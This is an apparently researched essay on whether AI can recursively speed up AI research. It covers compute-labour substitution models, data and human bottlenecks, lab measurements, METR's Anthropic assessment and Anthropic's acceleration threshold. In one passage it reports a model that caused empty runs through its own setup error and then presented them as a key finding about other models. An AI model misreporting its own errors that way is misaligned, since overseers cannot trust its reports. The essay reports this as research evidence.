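When the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is below 1, the two are complements, so as labour becomes abundant, the scarcity of experiments puts a ceiling on research effort. There is no ceiling when the elasticity is above 1, because the two are then substitutes.

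Whitfill and Wu show that the usual gain threshold, λ greater than β, applies only when s is above 1. When s is 1, λ times labour's weight must exceed β. With λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and equal weights, that product is only 0.4, so a loop that would otherwise have accelerated slows down. When s is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

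A loop that dies out for this reason could still have dramatic effects first. If s is 0.8, unlimited AI labour raises research effort up to 16-fold. With λ = 0.8, progress becomes about nine times as fast, until the growing difficulty of research erodes the gain. If s is 0.5, progress becomes only 1.7 times as fast with the same λ.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity by looking at how computing power per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in researchers' wages relative to the price of computing power between 2014 and 2024. If relative wages double and a laboratory then uses four times as much computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is 0.5.

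One study fitted two models to 27 yearly observations. In the first, computing power is an input to research, and its elasticity of substitution with labour is 2.58, so labour can easily replace it. In the second, the input is instead the number of experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest models, and the elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

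The two models reach different conclusions because they measure the price of computing power differently. One uses the price per unit, which fell sharply relative to wages. If computing power were a complement to labour, the laboratories should have spent a growing share of their budgets on people, who would have become the scarce input. They spent a growing share on computing power instead, which suggests that the two are substitutes. The other model uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose because the largest AI models grew faster than the unit price fell. If the unit price drops to a tenth while the largest model comes to need a thousand times as much computing power, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times more. By this measure, the laboratories were spending more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it, which suggests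 that computing power and labour are complements.

Neither model has good enough data to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The second model counts experiments by dividing research computing power by training computing power, so the fixed ratio implies that the number of experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A mistaken ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

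One result favours the second model. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have barely changed the elasticity, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu found the same contrast when they varied the data and methods. Still, no past laboratory had anything like a thousandfold increase in researchers on the same chips, so using either estimate for that case requires extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

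The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size are a reliable guide, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for acceleration, but a continuing gain would, because the number of useful experiments would keep growing without new chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that further research might improve this. They also accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

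To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI agents as the labour, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would have to be precise, because small differences after one doubling can become very large as labour grows. In the equal-weight case, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 33 per cent if s is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if s is 2, but when labour grows by a factor of 1,000, research effort is more than 100 times greater if s is 2 than if it is 0.5.

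### Data

A laboratory with enough chips could still run out of training data. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Human demonstrations will also become less useful once models outperform the people giving them.

How much this slows the loop depends on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, part of the progress that researchers credit to better methods came from filtering web text, which is probably a one-time gain. But Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic advances let a model get more out of the same data, in which case better algorithms would ease the shortage.

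Models can also produce their own data in fields where a program can check it, such as mathematics and programming. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is similar enough for the same method to work. He points out that models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 have since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research also has plenty of easy discoveries for a system that is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring subjects.

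This is a strong argument for the parts of AI research that are easy to check. An agent that rewrites software to run faster can measure the result in minutes, and a proof needs only a proof checker. But a new training method may need a full-size training run before anyone knows whether it works at that scale. For such methods, the shortage of data becomes a shortage of computing power. In biology and other experimental subjects, feedback also requires slow and expensive work in the physical world.

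### Growth spurts

AI is likely to speed up research unevenly because some of it is much easier to check, and this unevenness leads to growth spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in making trained models cheaper to run and in getting better work out of existing models. They expect smaller early gains in designing new architectures, where testing an idea costs more.

Suppose again that two necessary processes start with equal costs and AI can improve only one. A 1 per cent improvement in that process raises total efficiency by 1 per cent multiplied by the process's share of the total cost. Each time its cost halves, this share falls, from 50 per cent to 33, then 20, then 11. The feedback through that process weakens in proportion to its share, even if AI remains just as good at improving it.

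Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare a similar pattern to apple-picking. AI agents are plentiful and quickly find every improvement within their reach, then find little more until a more capable model is available. Running many agents at once would exhaust the easy improvements sooner, so progress would appear to accelerate until they ran out.

The usual reply is that better models can do harder tasks. A burst of growth ends only if AI fails to start automating the tasks that are holding it back, and Tadepalli's return on capability suggests that AI has been taking over new tasks quickly. But that estimate depends on METR's time horizon and on an assumption about how many very long tasks research contains. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which automating both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such obstacles, provided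 that automation spreads fast enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow everything else.

### When the gains stay inside AI research

Even a lasting acceleration may improve only the narrow capabilities that the self-improvement loop needs, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad capabilities that raise economic output.

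Suppose the feedback among algorithms and narrow capabilities adds up to 1.1, just above the threshold. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then raises its growth rate by about 7 per cent. Suppose also that the response of broad capabilities to better algorithms falls by 13 per cent with each doubling, perhaps because these capabilities depend on scarce real-world data. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling, while algorithms keep accelerating.

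A narrow system might still escape this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues imagine one that, while trying only to raise a benchmark score, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples or how to keep learning after its release. Either discovery would help in subjects where data is scarce.

Effects on the wider economy may take longer still. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey is weak evidence about the loop inside a laboratory, but it suggests that an acceleration there could continue for some time before it appeared in economic statistics. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay from May 2026, attributes the delay to adoption,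 regulation and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems, none of which a better model removes by itself.

### Chollet's and Naam's objections

François Chollet objected to the idea of an explosion more generally in his 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a better brain alone would gain little, because a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Most of a person's problem-solving ability comes from tools and knowledge that other people built. Chollet also thought that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better instruments for making discoveries, yet its progress has been roughly linear despite exponential growth in the number of scientists and the money they spend.

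The first argument counts against a program that rewrites its own code in isolation. It is weaker against a laboratory whose AI systems share its code, chips and past results and can work in very large numbers, because those systems have an environment and something like a culture.

The second depends on what is growing linearly. Chip density doubled about five times every decade, so the number of doublings grew linearly while the number of researchers grew exponentially. That fits Chollet's description of science, yet the return was nearly 5. Returns are far lower if linear progress means adding a fixed amount each decade rather than a fixed number of doublings. Historians have no agreed unit for the importance of a scientific discovery, so the observation about science doesn't show which case applies to AI.

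*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. For example, smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a smartphone had one. AI will meet limits too, but the argument does not show where they are. If AI far surpassed people before the loop leveled off, that would still satisfy most definitions of an intelligence explosion.

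The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself, though he still expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies. As Smith summarises the case, AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, continued acceleration needs exponentially more money and computing power, and there is no sign of acceleration yet. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic, based partly on unpublished data.

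Curves of capability against resources are poor evidence on this question, because they show how much capability outside resources produce. The strength of the loop depends on how much a better model speeds up the search for the next one. Suppose that doubling a model's score on some test takes a thousand times as much computing power, or algorithms a thousand times as efficient. With that same curve and an r of 1, the loop accelerates if the doubled score makes research 2,000 times as productive, but slows down if it makes research only twice as productive.

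Naam's overall estimate does address the loop, using a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own result is less pessimistic. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep accelerating itself. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 per cent, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. They based the 9 per cent on a speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff, and they consider that reported speed-up too high.

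The 15 per cent threshold assumes that r is 1, and it is inversely proportional to r. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to 8 per cent and, on the same figures, the loop has already passed it. If r is 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's interval, the threshold rises to 34 per cent and the loop falls far short of it. No current measurement of r is precise enough to show which result is right.

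### Revenue that buys more compute

Most of these objections assume a fixed stock of chips and data, but better AI earns more money, which pays for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can make AI progress accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

Take again the loop with elasticities of 0.5 from efficiency to capability and 0.6 from capability to discovery, in which existing discoveries help further ones with a strength of 0.5. The condition for acceleration, rearranged to make room for money, starts with the software loop:

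0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

This is below the threshold of 1. Now let 1 per cent more capability raise a laboratory's revenue by 0.4 per cent, and let its purchases grow in step with its revenue. If 1 per cent more training compute and data together make AI 0.7 per cent more capable, this adds 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. The extra revenue also buys chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. If 1 per cent more of these speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent, they add another

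0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.16.

The total is 1.04, so progress accelerates, although neither the software nor the spending could cause this alone. The numbers are illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues say that calibrating this version would require estimating five more elasticities, including how much economic output rises with AI capability.

The economic loop is slower than the software loop because someone has to build the chips and data centres. Local opposition can delay construction further. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The economic loop also exposes laboratories to financial risk, since they have to order computing power before they know what they will earn. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company that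 buys enough computing power for tenfold growth and grows only fivefold could go bankrupt.

So far, investors have covered much of the gap between what AI laboratories earn and what they spend. This lets computing power grow faster than revenue for a while, but the size of the economy ultimately limits spending. If spending on AI began at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of today's output in a little over four years. Spending could keep growing beyond that point only if AI first made the economy grow much faster.

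## What human programmers still supply

Chips, data and money limit a laboratory whether people or AI systems do its research. The claim that programmers become unnecessary is about human work, and AI systems could do most of that work long before they can do all of it.

### Bostrom's crossover

In his 2014 book, Bostrom divides the effort that improves an AI system into work by the system itself, by the project building it and by the rest of the world. He defines the "crossover" as the point after which the system contributes more than the other two combined.

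The independence threshold requires full autonomy, which is much harder to reach than the crossover. A laboratory whose AI does 95 per cent of the work is far past the crossover. But if the other 5 per cent includes a step that only people can do, research will stop as soon as the people leave.

The crossover is also hard to locate because defining it requires adding up separate contributions. When an experiment needs both an idea and the code to run it, neither achieves anything alone, so there is no natural way to decide which contributed more.

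### The last human tasks

Suppose people keep 5 per cent of the work, measured by how long it took before AI, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 5 days of human work and 9.5 days of AI work, so it finishes about seven times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If people keep a share h and AI does the rest s times as fast,

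overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s).

However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1 ÷ h, which is 20 when h is 5 per cent.

| Share kept by people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | no limit |

At the crossover by this measure, people still do half the work, so a laboratory can at most double its speed. The last human tasks matter more as AI gets faster. Automating the final 5 per cent of the work raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 times to 10 times if AI is ten times as fast as people, but from 17 times to 100 times if it is a hundred times as fast.

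The formula assumes that the human part takes as long as before, but it may take longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, reports that human review of code became a bottleneck as AI systems produced more of it. If extra checking doubles the human part in the example from 5 days to 10, the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 5.1.

People can also work on one project while agents work on another. Someone who used to spend a twentieth of each project choosing its direction could direct twenty projects at once with enough agents. Favaro and Clark therefore expect AI to keep speeding up research even if it never learns to choose directions well. But the agents need chips, and twenty parallel projects are worth less than one project that runs twenty times as fast if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

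### Acceleration with people, stagnation without them

Progress can keep accelerating with people involved in every round, as in Tadepalli's model, if their share of the work shrinks fast enough. Suppose AI does its part almost instantly, so the length of each round depends only on the human part. Each new model is the same percentage better than the last but takes 50 per cent more work to build, because the easy improvements have already been made. If each model also halves the share of the work that needs people, the amount of human work falls by a quarter each round. If the first round takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. If the human share stays at 5 per cent instead, they take 18, 27 and 41 months.

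A fully automatic loop can also slow down if it passes the independence threshold but not the gain threshold. Suppose a laboratory hands all its research to AI and becomes ten times as fast, so that the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes one month instead of ten. If the returns to research, r, are only 0.4, near the low end of the estimates, the following doublings take 2.3, 5.3 and 12 months in the Jones model with λ = 0.8 and β = 2. The laboratory reaches the 12-month doubling in less than nine months, and that doubling takes longer than the ten months people would have needed for the first one.

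### Who does what in 2026

As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

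If both figures are exact, engineers were merging up to 1.6 times as much code without Claude's help as they used to merge in total, since a fifth of eight is 1.6. More likely, the categories are imprecise. The code not credited to Claude includes files generated by other software, and the company's method misses some of Claude's work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI also makes it easy to produce code of very low value. It guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

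Anthropic's researchers gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even a fourfold gain per person would not make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments still take time and chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would require roughly ten times the boost it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. In Amdahl's formula, this eightfold difference corresponds to a modest disagreement about how much of the work AI labour cannot speed up, which is 49 per cent on Anthropic's estimate and 38 per cent on Redwood's.

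Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the original code is, so it is weak evidence about real training runs. The comparison with people and earlier models is still fair because all started from the same code.

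OpenAI reported in November 2026 on the research tasks that its staff delegate to agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without anyone stepping in during October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

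These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks agents can handle.

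Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In the October 2026 round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that work at this level still counts as failed because a person has to find and fix each mistake.

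In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models under test to finish their answers. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, which GPT-6 Astra reported as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch did remove one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. Epoch's work differs from training AI models, but both involve planning experiments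 and interpreting results.

Whether the leading laboratories have passed Bostrom's crossover depends on the measure. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. If each researcher also worked eight hours a day, agents did about 85 per cent of the hours. Anthropic's models write more than half of its code, measured by lines. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a stricter measure, the share of research and development that AI leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent by August 2026.

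In a survey, 101 OpenAI staff also answered a question close to Bostrom's. The median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If they judged correctly, the agents were worth less than the remaining 60 per cent of the team. That is well short of Cotra's parity, at which losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the people.

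### What people kept

OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic likewise finds that Claude falls furthest short of its staff in choosing goals.

Judging results takes a small share of the hours but can greatly raise a project's chance of success. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and agents have a 46 per cent chance of completing each one. If nobody notices failures, only about one project in 2,400 succeeds. If a reliable judge catches every failure and the agents can try each task up to five times, with the same chance each time, about 62 per cent of projects succeed. Real agents would do worse, because repeated attempts often fail on the same problems. People also intervene in the agents' work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that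 over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Granting computing power differs from the other human contributions because it depends on authority more than skill. A model might already be able to divide up a computing budget sensibly, but the company decides whether to let it. Better models therefore automatically reduce the share of code that people write, but people keep the decision to start an expensive training run until they choose to give it up.

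People also make the chips, build the data centres, connect them to electricity and replace parts that break. A program that edits its own code does not reduce this work, and even a laboratory with no human researchers would depend on it. A strict definition of independence would require doing without these workers too, but the claim about programmers requires only that the research and engineering continue without people.

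### Is research judgement a lasting barrier?

Research judgement, often called taste, includes choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tried to measure part of it using 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the tested model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

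Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so they were easier to win than typical decisions. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. With win rates of 64 and 20 per cent, a model would match researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions left room for improvement. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments.

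In another project, Anthropic's agents did almost all the work. People gave them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and a way to score the answer. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings. They reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

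*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study with a less favourable result. Researchers gave agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, without showing them the papers. Human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising that an approach had failed.

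The two results are compatible. People supplied the evaluator in Anthropic's project, so the agents could tell after every experiment whether they were making progress, but the agents in the NeurIPS study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

Salvaggio thinks this difference reflects how companies train their models. Much recent progress comes from rewarding models for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. That progress doesn't show that models are also improving at research that no program can check. It may take months to learn whether a researcher's judgement was good, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. *RSI Is the New AGI* suggests that several breakthroughs may still separate agents that carry out engineers' requests from agents that could manage the whole effort.

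Favaro and Clark accept that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce good judgement, but they doubt that AI research needs much of it. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this work well. Favaro and Clark add that models may lack taste only for a while, as they once lacked the ability to explain jokes.

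Researchers at OpenAI said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last, but those interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. The computer scientist John Thickstun, quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), says that earlier efforts to have models improve AI systems brought minor gains and no great creative leaps.

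A laboratory can partly replace judgement with computing power. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and one in twenty of an agent's does, the agent needs four times as many experiments to find each improvement. This is practical when an experiment takes minutes on a few chips, but not when it requires a full-size training run. Judgement is therefore likely to remain a barrier longest where experiments need a lot of computing power.

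Models have improved at judgement within months, so the evidence so far does not support calling it a permanent barrier. But the best results come from settings where people chose the problem and defined success, so it is too early to treat judgement as nearly solved.

### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to, a practical version of Ashby's objection that a machine can only appear to organise itself. Salvaggio argues that self-improvement depends on how well an automated signal replaces human judgement in a particular task. A laboratory may have an excellent replacement for the person who tests whether code runs but a poor one for the person who decides what to build.

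On this view, a self-improving system could get worse if people were removed from it completely. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. Many agents built from the same model tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas, so they need varied input from outside the group. At present, much of that variety comes from people. An automated laboratory could look for it in new data, differently trained models or experiments with surprising results, so the argument makes varied input a condition for success but does not prove that people must supply it.

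If the "self" is a whole company, with its staff, chips and current models, the model that supposedly improves itself may be easier to replace than the people around it. The loop would stop without chips, and without staff nobody would set priorities or approve the next training run. But if the company lost access to its own coding model and had to use a competitor's, its research would probably continue, perhaps more slowly.

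This also suggests a test of the claim that programmers become unnecessary. A laboratory could give its agents a fixed amount of computing power and a broad goal, such as training a better small model, and leave them alone for several months. A second group of agents would get the same resources and a few human researchers. If the first group kept finding improvements, that small loop would have passed the independence threshold. The difference between the two groups' results would measure what the people still added.

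## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

By late 2026, several groups had tried to measure how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies. Their estimates range from 1.4 times to 12 times, largely because they measured different things. Engineers getting four times as much done doesn't necessarily make their company's models improve four times as fast. Even if the models improve twice as fast, the loop may not have passed the gain threshold, because growing supplies of chips and staff also drive progress.

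### Output per researcher

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that in a standard economic model, the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's engineers would increase researchers' output by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. This holds if each line of code is worth as much as before, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else.

The estimated rise in researchers' overall output barely depends on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code replaces other work badly, researchers will have moved time into thinking and discussion, and coding might take only 17 per cent of their day. AI must then have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive to explain the eightfold rise in code, and overall output rises 2.75 times. If code replaces other work well, researchers might code 95 per cent of the time. Each hour of coding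 then need only be 4.2 times as productive, and overall output rises 3.07 times.

It is less certain that the new lines are worth as much as the old ones. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the trial's central estimate, a factor of 1.83, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and mentions that others at METR disagree.

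Kwa estimates the overall speed of research from researchers' productivity, using AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule that the speed of research is proportional to the speed of labour raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, research is 1.77 times as fast when researchers are 2.83 times as productive, and doubling the speed of research requires them to be 3.5 times as productive.

Self-reports are harder to interpret. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Both figures may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. The highest figure comes from informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, in which staff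 said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

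METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
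| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main result amounts to nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. But Brinsa points out that the 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. A model that goes from solving 80 to 90 per cent of a set of tasks has advanced a long way if the remaining tasks are much harder, but only slightly if they are a little harder. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks, which they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks.

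METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more ideas. METR thought other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

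METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This counts against the view that a shortage of experiments is about to stall the loop, but outsiders cannot tell how strongly because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements and METR's forecasts. METR says the redactions cover most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers.

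The public therefore has METR's judgement and a benchmark trend that would be weak evidence alone. METR's judgement is valuable because METR controlled its own methods and saw data that no other outsider has described. But it reviewed records and interviewed staff without testing the unreleased models, and its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life" there. AI had therefore not reached the independence threshold as of October.

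### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

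The company quickly changed its view of how close it was to this threshold. In April it said the acceleration was well short of a doubling. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), it said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on research as in line with current trends.

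METR read a private version of the August report, in which one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

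In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold, but the next day it said that the company had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based the second statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed progress.

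Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the public evidence already shows that the policy's threshold has been crossed. Whether it does depends on how one reads the policy. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, short of a doubling. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest earlier one, whereas METR compared it with a period that may have been slow. But the policy requires only that the attribution to AI be plausible, and METR judges overall that the pace has doubled.

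A threshold based on the pace of research covers the case where AI greatly speeds up research before automating all of it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

### How the 15 and 9 per cent are built

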